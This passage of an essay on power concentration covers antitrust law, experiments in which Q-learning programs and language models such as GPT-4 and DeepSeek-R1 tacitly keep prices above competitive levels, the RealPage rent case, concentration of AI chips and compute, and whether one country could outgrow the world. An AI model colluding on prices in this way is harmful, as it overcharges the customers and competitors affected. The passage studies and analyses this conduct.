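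Antitrust law protects competition in markets, which is different from preventing political control. Judge Learned Hand did think that Congress in 1890 wanted to end great concentrations of capital "because of the helplessness of the individual before them", but since the late 1970s American courts have mostly read the law as protecting consumers from high prices, poor quality and slow innovation. A judge who helps OpenAI compete with Google has succeeded by that standard. Someone worried about power concentration may instead see two very powerful companies where there was one, and ask who can check either of them.

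American courts also deliberately exclude most political influence from monopoly law. In 1961 the Supreme Court heard a case about railways that had run a publicity campaign for laws against their competitors, the trucking companies. It held that the Sherman Act does not cover attempts to persuade the government, even by firms that want to destroy their rivals. In Hadshar's story, the Act would therefore do little to restrict Apex's effort to win seats on the Oversight Council. The government could sue to stop the merger with Paradox, but only if the president still wanted it to.

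The thresholds in the Digital Markets Act would miss Apex's most important business as well, because they are based on millions of users and the company's power came from advising a council of nine. A size test for AI power would need to measure something else, such as how much a government relies on one supplier. Speed is another problem, since the Google case has already lasted about as long as Apex took to go from its first breakthrough to lasting control. A court's order also works only while the company is weaker than the state that enforces it, and it may not be when power is extremely concentrated.

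### The four questions

Google certainly aimed to remain the default. It is less clear whether it aimed to cripple its rivals, partly because it kept fewer records than it could have. Google deleted internal chats after 24 hours unless an employee chose to save them, and it trained staff to avoid antitrust terms in writing. Mehta criticised this sharply but imposed no penalty, because the missing messages would not have changed his decision on liability. Nothing in the case suggests that Google wanted control over anything beyond its markets.

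Google must have foreseen the effect of defaults. In 2006 it complained to competition authorities that Microsoft planned to make its own search engine the default in Internet Explorer. Google later estimated how much it would lose on Apple's devices without the default.

Without Google, another search engine would probably have come to lead, because data and advertising give an advantage to whoever is ahead. That company would also have had strong reasons to pay to be the default search engine. The structural explanation therefore accounts well for why one search engine became dominant, but less well for why it stayed dominant so long, because a leader that made no exclusive deals would have left its rivals a way into the market.

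Deliberate entrenchment is much easier to show in Google's case than in those of OpenAI or the restricted models. Google signed the contracts, renewed them for years and paid more than its competitors could afford, and a court found that the contracts maintained its monopoly. The appeals court could still overturn that finding.

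## Pricing algorithms that keep prices high without an agreement

Google protected its position with contracts that its managers negotiated and signed. Several firms can also hold power over a market together if none of them cuts its price to win customers from the others. When managers secretly agree to this, they form a cartel, which is a plot in the ordinary sense. But economists have found that pricing software can also keep prices high in simulated markets without being told to, even when the programs can communicate only through their prices. Because the markets are simulated, the researchers know what instructions the software had and can rerun the same market with one thing changed.

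### What two sellers gain by not competing

Suppose two shops sell similar products that cost them $1 each. Every day 100 people consider buying from one shop, from the other or from neither. The figures below follow from the demand formula in Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, in which a shop charging *p* while its rival charges *r* sells

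100 × e^((2 − p)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − p)/0.25) + e^((2 − r)/0.25) + 1].

| Prices | Shop A sells | Shop A's profit | Shop B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | 47 | $22 | $22 |
| Both charge $1.92 | 37 | $34 | $34 |
| A charges $1.66, B charges $1.92 | 62 | $41 | $20 |

If both shops charge the competitive price of $1.47, neither can earn more by changing its price alone. This price is above cost because the products differ a little and some customers prefer one shop. A single owner of both shops would charge the monopoly price of $1.92.

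At $1.92, either shop could earn $7 more today by dropping to $1.66. If the other shop responded by charging $1.47, and both stayed there, the shop that cut its price first would earn over $11 a day less than if it had left its price alone. A seller that expects retaliation and cares about later profits will therefore keep its price up. Economists call a price collusive when sellers hold it above the competitive level in this way. They call the collusion tacit if the sellers never discuss it.

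### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would reach such prices. They used Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices that the two sellers could have charged last period, and a column for every price it could charge now. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation, and after every period the program updates one cell:

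new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the next situation).

The number α sets how much the latest experience counts, and δ (0.95 in the main experiments) sets how much future profit counts. The programs start with no knowledge of the market. They choose prices at random at first, then increasingly choose the price with the highest estimate.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated markets for each combination of settings. On average, profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. For the two shops above, 85% would mean a profit of about $32 a day each.

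High prices alone don't prove collusion, since a poor program might fail to discover that cutting its price would raise its profit. So once prices had settled, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period and recorded the response. From a typical price of 1.78, the other program cut its price by about 13% in the next period. Both then gradually raised their prices, in most cases returning to the old level after five to seven periods. More than 95% of the forced cuts reduced the overall profit of the program that made the cut.

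Two more tests support this reading. When the programs had no memory of past prices, and so could not retaliate, profits stayed close to the competitive level. Profits also fell sharply when the programs gave little weight to the future. With δ at 0.35, they captured only 16% of the possible gain.

### One changed sentence

Fish and colleagues gave the same job to GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. In each of 300 periods, the model received prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 earlier periods, along with notes it had written the period before. The researchers told it in plain English to make long-run profit its top priority, without mentioning cooperation or price wars or revealing that its competitor was also a computer program.

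The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. The first ended by telling the model not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The second reminded it that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both led to prices above the competitive price of 1.47. With the reminder, the average price was 1.69. With the first version, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the monopoly level. Models given the first version also answered, when asked, that a lower price usually sells more, so the reminder did not supply missing knowledge.

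Some of the models' notes included warnings against starting a price war. To test whether such warnings affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced the model's notes with a similar warning, and had the model set the price again. Prices rose by about 0.04 on average, or roughly 5% of the monopoly markup. This is good evidence that the warnings raised prices, but the effect was small, and only 239 of more than 88,000 sentences in the models' plans mentioned price wars.

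In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had produced the higher prices. The average price was 1.79, about two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, so two years of progress in language models had not removed the effect.

### Where the effect breaks down

Real competitors rarely run identical software. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using the open model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed "patient" models to maximise profit over a long period and "short-sighted" ones to maximise it over a short period.

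| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted model | 10% |
| Two models, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| A patient model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

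Most differences between sellers weakened the effect, as did adding a fourth or fifth competitor. Model size was an exception, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used a harsher market in which the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. They paired seven standard learning algorithms, not including Q-learning, in every combination. Of the 21 pairings without the UCB algorithm, 20 ended near the competitive price after ten million periods. Two copies of UCB kept prices close to the highest level allowed.

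Whether language models kept prices high in this market depended on how the researchers connected them to it. Two models kept prices high when they saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a price every period. But when the models received only summaries and set probabilities over a range of prices every 25 periods, prices fell towards the competitive level. So a regulator could not predict a seller's prices just from reading the instructions and knowing which model the seller used.

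Whether pricing algorithms collude depends on their settings, so it would be wrong to claim that they do in general. This is not very reassuring, though, because a seller can't easily tell in advance whether the set-up it has bought will collude.

An older objection is that the programs learn too slowly to matter. At typical settings, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take years even if each period lasted a few minutes. But profits started to rise much earlier, and a company could train its program in a simulation first. When the researchers gave trained programs new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, but the programs recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Language models don't need this training, so the objection hardly applies to them.

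The simulated markets are also very simple. Adding competitors to the Q-learning experiment reduced the profit gain to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. The gain fell below 60% when a seller entered and left at random, and the retaliation was then often too mild to make price cuts unprofitable. In real markets, products, costs and customers also change, and no simulation can settle how much these changes matter.

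### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for stations whose pricing changed abruptly, because they did not know which stations had bought the software. They found that most of the changes happened around the time the software became available.

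Comparing stations with and without the software could mislead, because a station might adopt it when its local market was already changing. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions at each petrol brand's headquarters to predict adoption at its stations, since a decision for a whole brand is less likely to reflect conditions in one local market.

In the working paper version, Assad and her co-authors reported that adopting pricing software raised margins by 9% on average, but only at stations with local competitors. If the software had only predicted demand or wholesale costs better, it should have helped stations without competitors too. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did.

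One would expect this pattern if the software weakened competition. It does not prove that the programs had learned to retaliate, since the researchers could observe prices but not the software's rules. They also had no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any petrol brand or software company. But the study addresses part of the objection about simple markets, because it covered real stations with real customers.

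High prices can also come from a mistake, even when no seller is deterring another from cutting prices. Software that ignores competitors when it estimates demand may underestimate how many customers a lower price would attract. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) examines errors of this kind, partly with a demand model calibrated to American rental housing.

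### The missing agreement

Managers who agree to fix prices break American law. But Calvano and colleagues point out that antitrust policy typically targets only explicit agreements, and the pricing programs in their experiments "leave no trace whatever of concerted action". The rule used against Google does not apply either, because it covers a single dominant firm, and neither of two equal sellers is dominant.

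Courts have good reasons to require an agreement. A petrol station that watches the prices across the road and matches them may be competing hard. If a court banned high prices in themselves, it would have to decide what each seller should charge. Judges could also be lenient about tacit collusion while people were thought to be bad at it, but software weakens that assumption.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a company's pricing program and test it in a simulation of its market, which they could not do with a human manager. Given Bichler and colleagues' results, the test would also have to reproduce the data the program receives, how often it sets prices, and the pricing methods its competitors use.

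American officials have had more success where competitors shared a supplier. In August 2024 the Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that RealPage helped landlords fix prices and pushed them to accept its recommendations automatically (Williams 2025, *DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Lawsuit With RealPage*). RealPage denied breaking the law.

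In the experiments, each program had only public prices and its own results. RealPage's software could use confidential information from competing landlords, which people had chosen to supply. The government could therefore challenge the contracts and data exchanges without having to show that a program had worked out a collusive strategy by itself.

RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025, without admitting wrongdoing or paying a penalty. It agreed to stop using competitors' non-public data to set rents. A judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). North Carolina's own case continues, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

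Renters also sued, and in October 2026 a court approved settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and property managers, who deny wrongdoing. IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* reports that payments will take account of estimated overcharges of 2% to 13%, depending on the local market. The court has not ruled on whether the landlords broke the law, and the renters' claims against RealPage continue.

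Removing shared data may help prevent coordination. Keppo and colleagues think their result on unequal data supports the government's theory in the RealPage case. But their experiment gave one seller less information than the other, whereas the settlement removes confidential data from RealPage's recommendations to every landlord. Two programs with access to public prices might still coordinate, as the Q-learning programs did.

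### Market power without political power

This evidence is all about the power to charge more, usually in a market with very few sellers. The experiments show that a group can exercise that power jointly even if none of its human members plotted, met or reached a shared understanding. They do not show that programs could coordinate in the same way to control a government. Prices are unusually easy to coordinate because each seller can see what the other did, measure the effect on its own profits and respond in the next period. Political control involves many different kinds of decision, and the people affected can organise, vote or change the law, as they still can when a landlord overcharges by 13%.

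### The four questions

The researchers in the experiments told the programs to maximise profit, as most companies tell their managers to do. Nobody was aiming for control, or even for high prices as such. In the RealPage case, the government and the renters alleged a deliberate scheme, but no court has decided whether there was one.

Foresight depends on what the seller knows when choosing the software. Fish and colleagues describe a merchant who asks ChatGPT whether it will lead him to collude and is told it won't. If he then relies on that answer, he is at most negligent. A manager who has read the experiments and installs the same kind of program is closer to reckless, particularly if the manager doesn't tell it to avoid collusion. Keppo and colleagues found that language models respond to explicit instructions to do so, which makes omitting this simple precaution hard to excuse. But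 the manager still doesn't know that high prices are practically certain, because they depend on the competitor and on details of the set-up.

Knowingly choosing such software therefore amounts to intent only in some cases. A seller who picks a program because it discourages competitors from cutting prices intends to keep prices high, even if the program sets them, while a seller who picks it to save staff time does not. A seller who tries several programs and keeps the most profitable, without asking why it earns more, falls between the two. That seller may end up with a collusive program, but this is not inevitable, because when Fish and colleagues set their two versions of the instructions against each other, the version that mentioned lower prices earned more. Even a seller who intends to keep prices high may not have broken American law, because one company's intent is not an agreement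 with another company.

In the German areas with two stations, margins rose only when both adopted the software, so either station could apparently have prevented the increase by not adopting it. The harm would then not be structural on Shah and colleagues' definition, because a single actor could have prevented it, even though nobody need have planned it. The structural explanation can still hold if we ask whether a different station owner would have acted differently, since another owner would have had the same reasons to buy the software.

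The retaliation that Calvano and colleagues observed helps entrench high prices by making it unprofitable to cut them. But no person designed it, and it gives the sellers little protection against a new competitor or a regulator. If RealPage did push landlords to accept its prices automatically, that would be much closer to deliberate entrenchment, because it would have discouraged the landlords most likely to charge less from doing so.

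## Ownership of AI chips and data centres

A company that wants to train frontier AI models needs compute, which means AI chips and the data centres that house them. This makes it much harder to challenge a leading AI company than to open a petrol station near one that overcharges. The research organisation Epoch AI expects worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026 (*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026). Revenue from one generation of models can also pay for the chips to train the next. If that makes the leader's advantage grow every year, one company could end up running most of the world's AI without planning to or shutting anyone out.

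So far, a few companies have kept a firm hold on the hardware, but the lead in models has changed hands many times.

### How a lead in compute can grow

A company with more chips can run more experiments, train a better model and serve more customers. Customers pay for the better model, and the company uses the money to buy or rent more chips. Investors often speed this up by paying for chips before the revenue arrives. The company can use the same chips for research, training and serving customers. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and half to serve users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

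Fixed costs favour the larger company, since training a given model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. When chips are scarce, a company that has already contracted for next year's supply will also get them before a rival with just as much money. AI could add to the advantage by doing some of the research. A company can't double its number of top researchers overnight, but if its models can do their work, it can use extra chips to do more research.

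Suppose company A has 200 units of compute and company B has 100. Each unit earns $2 a year. Both companies spend 75% of their revenue on new chips, which cost $1 a unit and last one year. A earns $400 and buys 300 units, while B earns $200 and buys 150. Both grow by half every year, so A always has twice as much compute as B.

Reinvestment alone therefore keeps the gap proportional. For the ratio to grow, a company that doubles its compute must more than double its revenue. If revenue is *k* × compute^*b*, where *k* and *b* are the same for both companies, then

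next year's ratio of A to B = (this year's ratio)^*b*.

The share of revenue reinvested, the price of chips and *k* all cancel out, so only *b* matters. A pulls away if *b* is above 1, which economists call increasing returns to scale, and B catches up if *b* is below 1.

| Assumption | Ratio at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue proportional to compute (*b* = 1) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
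| Increasing returns (*b* = 1.2) | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Diminishing returns (*b* = 0.8) | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| *b* = 1, with a fixed cost of $60 a year | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 7.4 |

In the last row, each company must spend $60 a year of its chip budget on research that costs the same whatever the company's size. A still grows, but B shrinks from 100 units to about 52 in three years. If chips lasted several years, B would grow too, but the ratio of A to B would still rise, though more slowly.

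The value of *b* is hard to observe. It will be high if customers pay only for the best model and low if a cheaper one is nearly as good. Differences between companies other than how many chips they have also matter a great deal. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was using the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, while OpenAI was using 1.7 million. Yet Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, which Epoch AI describes as the fastest growth ever for a company of its size.

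In a more realistic illustration of compounding, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. OpenAI's compute and the world total grew at roughly those rates in 2025, but the calculation assumes that the difference in growth rates will last. Once the two companies were using most of the world's chips, their compute could grow only about as fast as chip production. Epoch AI thinks production could keep up with fourfold growth only if AI dramatically accelerated the whole economy.

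### Concentration at each layer

The figures for chip design come from Stead and Hobbs, those for manufacturing from Counterpoint Research's *Global Pure-Foundry Market Share*, and those for hardware ownership and use from Epoch AI. A foundry is a factory that makes chips designed by other companies.

| Layer | Largest companies | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | 83% | Value of AI chips sold, first quarter of 2026 |
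| Chip manufacture | TSMC, of Taiwan | 75% | Foundry revenue, third quarter of 2026 |
| Ownership of AI chips | Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle | 71% | Computing power, end of 2025 |
| Use of AI chips | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI | Probably under half | Computing power, end of 2025 |

Google owns about a quarter of all AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent almost all the compute they use. No comparable share of sales exists for models, but Artificial Analysis (2026), which ranks models on a set of tests, put Anthropic first in September, followed by OpenAI and Meta.

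Stead and Hobbs use three shares to show how concentrated the hardware is. Besides Nvidia's 83%, they write that TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of AI compute. The last two figures seem to differ from the original data.

The two-thirds share probably comes from Epoch AI, which gave that figure for five companies, including Meta and Oracle. Its fuller estimate for the same five is 71%. Meta owned roughly 10% and Oracle owned some as well, so the three companies that Stead and Hobbs name owned less than about 61%. Owning chips is also different from controlling how they are used, since cloud companies rent many of them out.

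The figure for TSMC probably comes from *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varas and Varadarajan, 2021), which calculated that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips, those below 10 nanometres, in 2019. The figure covers the capacity of all factories in Taiwan, but TrendForce later repeated it as TSMC's own share of production. Industry association figures reported in Tom's Hardware put Taiwan's share of such chips at 69% by 2022, and South Korea's at 31%. TSMC may still make around 90% of the very newest chips, but the 2019 figure can't establish that.

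The 83% figure for Nvidia may come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which estimates what each designer's chips cost. If so, the figure overstates Nvidia's share of computing power, because Epoch AI values Nvidia's chips at the price customers pay, including Nvidia's profit, but values the chips Google designs for itself at what Google pays its suppliers. Most of Epoch AI's estimates of chip numbers could also be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5.

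Hardware is still very concentrated after these corrections. The corrections matter for judging who might hold power, because three companies could coordinate more easily than five, and a government can put pressure on all the factories on an island, whoever owns them.

### Spending and revenue in 2026

Except for TSMC's revenue, which TrendForce reports, these figures come from Epoch AI.

| Item | Amount | Status |
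|---|---|---|
| Worldwide capital spending on AI | Approaching $1 trillion a year | Estimate |
| OpenAI's spending on compute in 2026 | $50 billion, about three times the 2025 amount | Plan, from testimony by Brockman |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | About $3 billion in the first quarter, $6 billion in the second | Press reports, unaudited |
| Anthropic's annualised revenue | From $9 billion to $30 billion during the first quarter, near $45 billion by May | Reported, unaudited |
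| TSMC's revenue, first quarter | Nearly $36 billion | Market researcher's figure |

Annualised revenue is a company's revenue over a recent short period, scaled up to a full year. The $45 billion figure for May is therefore what Anthropic would earn in a year if sales stayed at that month's level, not what it had already earned. Even so, the increase is large enough to show a company using revenue to get more chips. In April alone, Anthropic signed expansions with Amazon and Google and added the cloud company CoreWeave as a supplier. It also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to Musk's xAI, and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year, which is more than it spent on all its compute in 2025.

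The large cloud companies, or hyperscalers, have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4 came out in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). This spending now takes up most of the operating profits of the companies leading the expansion. Those companies have less room to speed up than the developers who rent from them do. They could borrow or raise more money, but they can't keep increasing the share of profits they invest.

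### How long a leading model lasts

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests of AI models, for 352 days. From February 2024 to June 2026, Epoch AI counted 17 more models in first place. They stayed there for a median of about seven weeks, and none lasted 100 days. If more compute reliably produced a growing lead in quality, one would expect the time in first place to have increased.

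Counting each new leading model overstates competition between companies, however, because some of these models replaced others from the same company. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 overtook the company's own o3-pro, and GPT-5 Pro then overtook GPT-5. GPT-5 Pro scored only half a point more than GPT-5's 150, well within the margin of error. Together, the three models kept OpenAI in the lead from June until November, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook them. OpenAI regained the lead about three weeks later. OpenAI models also held five of the six longest leads in Epoch AI's data. The lead has moved between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so there is real competition, but among very few companies.

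Open-weight models are not far behind the leading models. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that they lagged by about three months on average. For the period from January 2026, it estimated four months, or 8 points on its index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer for some tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports about seven months on a test that involves assembling furniture from photographs, and six to seven months for hacking. A longer lag in hacking means that restricting the release of a leading model can be effective for longer.

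A four-month lag limits how much a leader can earn from each model, since customers can soon get similar quality from someone else. Chinese companies show that a developer can stay fairly close with much less compute. They own just over 5% of the world's total, excluding smuggled chips and computing they rent abroad, but their best models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. If AI progress speeds up, though, the same lag will mean a larger difference in ability, and a company seven months behind could be several generations behind.

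### Changing models on the same hardware

Ownership of the hardware became more concentrated, even as the lead in models kept passing between developers. The five largest owners' share of AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. TSMC's share of foundry revenue rose from 65% in the second quarter of 2024 to 75% in the third quarter of 2026.

Control of AI hardware shifts slowly. A developer can overtake another with a better training run, and customers can switch models quickly. But AI chips usually stay in service for several years, and OpenAI mostly rents them through long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A rival foundry needs factories, machines and years of practice before it can match TSMC.

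The other reason is that every developer needs hardware, including whichever one has just taken the lead. If OpenAI loses customers to Anthropic, some of the money moves from Microsoft and Oracle to Amazon and Google, but most of it stays among the same five companies. Open models don't change this pattern much, because anyone can download one for free but someone still has to pay for the chips that run it.

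Nvidia's lead in chip design may be less stable than TSMC's lead in manufacturing. According to Epoch AI, Google has computing power equivalent to 5 million Nvidia H100s, almost 4 million of which comes from chips Google designed itself, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. These chips give developers an alternative to Nvidia, but a customer that switches may still depend on TSMC. Counterpoint Research attributes the foundry industry's growth in early 2026 mainly to orders for AI chips, both custom designs and processors of the kind Nvidia sells, and TSMC receives about three-quarters of that industry's revenue.

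Owners of scarce hardware could raise the rent, serve their own laboratories first or turn a customer away. Google has the clearest incentive to do this, since it runs DeepMind and also rents chips to Anthropic, one of DeepMind's main competitors. But about half of Google's compute for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which earns money from customers like Anthropic. Developers also use several providers. OpenAI now uses Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google, so none of them could easily impose terms on it. These companies' combined control of the hardware would become political power only if they acted together, or if a government forced them to.

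### Ordinary investment and exclusion

A company can buy many chips without trying to keep others out. Judge Hand faulted Alcoa for doubling its capacity before anyone else could enter the business, and a cloud company building data centres as fast as it can may look similar. But the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, which suggests that the new data centres are meeting existing demand. It would be different if a company reserved chips and left them idle, or paid a supplier not to sell to its rivals.

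Several recent deals don't fit a strategy of denying computing power to competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI each buy from several cloud companies, so those contracts can't require them to use only one. xAI rented its competitor Anthropic a data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. That deal could still leave less computing power for other developers, because they can't rent the same data centre. If the contract also stopped xAI from renting its remaining capacity to anyone else, that restriction would need a separate justification.

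Cross-investment is harder to judge. A cloud company buys a stake in a developer, and the developer spends much of the money on the investor's cloud. The developer gets compute it might not otherwise afford, and the investor gains a large customer and perhaps some influence over a competitor. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported on three such partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The cloud companies had obtained rights to a share of the developers' revenue, some rights of control or exclusivity, and commitments to spend much of the investment on their services. The staff warned that this could make it expensive for developers to switch cloud providers and give the investors sensitive information about them, but did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

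Two months later, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it could not investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. It thought Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained control. In July 2025 the authority's inquiry into cloud computing concluded that competition was not working well and recommended a further investigation of Amazon and Microsoft. The inquiry covered cloud services in general, so its conclusions don't show that either company kept AI developers away from chips.

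xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft raises the same issue. The turnover of leading models supports the judge's doubts about xAI's claims. It is weaker evidence about the hardware, where a harmful contract could raise every rival's costs without stopping any of them from briefly having the best model.

### The four questions

The companies aim to win customers, and some aim for a commanding lead, as Sutskever did for OpenAI in 2017. We can't tell from the spending figures whether a buyer wants to outspend its competitors or to control a society.

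Managers at these companies almost certainly know that high costs keep smaller companies out. Since Epoch AI published its calculation in May 2026, anyone planning a large expansion has also had a public warning that one or two developers could gain lasting control. But that outcome is far from practically certain, because it depends on *b* staying above 1, on investors' patience and on the supply of chips.

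If TSMC had never existed, another foundry would probably lead the industry. *TSMC Critical chip global power competition* (2023) attributes the shortage of competitors to the high fixed cost of a plant and the expertise it requires, and both would favour any company that got ahead. But nobody could take over if TSMC stopped making AI chips tomorrow. Samsung, the next largest foundry, has 6% of the market and is still trying to get enough working chips out of its newest process.

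TSMC's competitors have made some progress. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung had chips from their 2-nanometre processes on the market in early 2026, and forecasts that TSMC's first would not arrive until the third quarter. TSMC's market share still rose. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) forecast that the United States would have 28% of the world's capacity for advanced logic chips by 2032, up from none in 2022. TSMC is building some of those American factories itself, so chipmaking could spread to more countries without involving more companies.

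Any single cloud company is easier to replace, as OpenAI's list of suppliers shows, and any single developer is easier still. A structural explanation therefore accounts well for why some small group owns most of the hardware, but less well for what a particular owner does with it. Google, for example, could refuse to rent chips to Anthropic even if Amazon were willing to.

Most of the entrenchment so far is a by-product of long contracts and expensive factories. Some of it is deliberate, because investors in the partnerships negotiated for exclusivity and for commitments to spend money with them. Those terms may have been fair compensation for the risk of investing, or a way to restrict future competitors. The negotiating records would help show which, as would evidence of whether investors offered the same money without the restrictions.

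## One country that outgrows the rest of the world

A company with twice its rival's compute pulls further ahead only if doubling its compute more than doubles its revenue. Similarly, a country with a larger economy could pull further ahead if AI made large economies grow faster than small ones. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead big enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". Davidson looks for an economic way to get one, rather than the more obvious way of military superiority.

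He concludes that the leader probably could outgrow everyone else, but only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop other countries from copying its technology. He describes the analysis as speculative and its conclusions as tentative.

### How a constant lag becomes a growing lead

In recent history, countries' economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling their output about every 30 years. An economy that grows exponentially expands by the same percentage every year, however large it gets, so two economies with the same growth rate keep the same relative size.

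Growth is superexponential if the growth rate keeps rising. Davidson thinks this could happen once AI can do both mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output to spend on still more of them. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

As an illustration, suppose two economies start at sizes 1.0 and 0.8, and each grows by 0.05 times its size squared per year. The larger one starts with growth of 5% a year and the smaller one with 4%, and each rate doubles when that economy doubles. An economy that starts at size *s* reaches, after *t* years, a size of

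*s* ÷ (1 − 0.05 × *s* × *t*).

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Ratio under equal exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 18 | 10 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| 19 | 20 | 3.3 | 6 | 1.25 |
| 19.8 | 100 | 3.8 | 26 | 1.25 |

The larger economy passes 99% of the combined output less than three weeks before the end of year 20. The formula gives it an infinite size at year 20, which is impossible, so real growth would have to slow down before then.

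The smaller economy becomes almost five times as large without ever shrinking, following exactly the same path as the larger one five years behind. A five-year lag matters little while an economy takes ten years to double, but a great deal once it doubles in months. In a similar calculation by Davidson, a country whose economy is 50% larger than another's is 14 years ahead at today's growth of about 3% a year. If it stays 14 years ahead until output doubles every two years, its economy will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large.

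### Trade

This example treats each country as self-contained. Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any one member. If the economy of size 0.8 formed a bloc with a third economy of size 0.4, the bloc would start at 1.2 and outgrow the leader. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could form a larger bloc and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest of the world.

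He thinks the United States could outgrow the rest of the world through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If American output grew eightfold while everyone else's stayed the same, the American share would be about 72%. The same calculation for China gives two-thirds. The comparison with Britain is loose because the British figures cover four centuries, most of them before the Industrial Revolution, and a country that starts with 1% has much more room to grow relative to others. A bloc would need less growth than a single country. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce just over half of world output, though almost all of them would have to join.

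A country that stopped trading would also lose things it can't make. Chip factories depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and Davidson imagines the United States having to rediscover everything ASML knows before it could produce more chips. But if a sudden break cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, the leader's share of world output would stay the same. The leader could also stop trading gradually, so that its growth slowed but its output never fell. Davidson thinks a country might accept this if its output was doubling every few weeks, because its growth would be slower for only a few weeks. At anything like today's growth rates, though, rebuilding the chip industry would cost far more than most governments would willingly pay.

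### Copying

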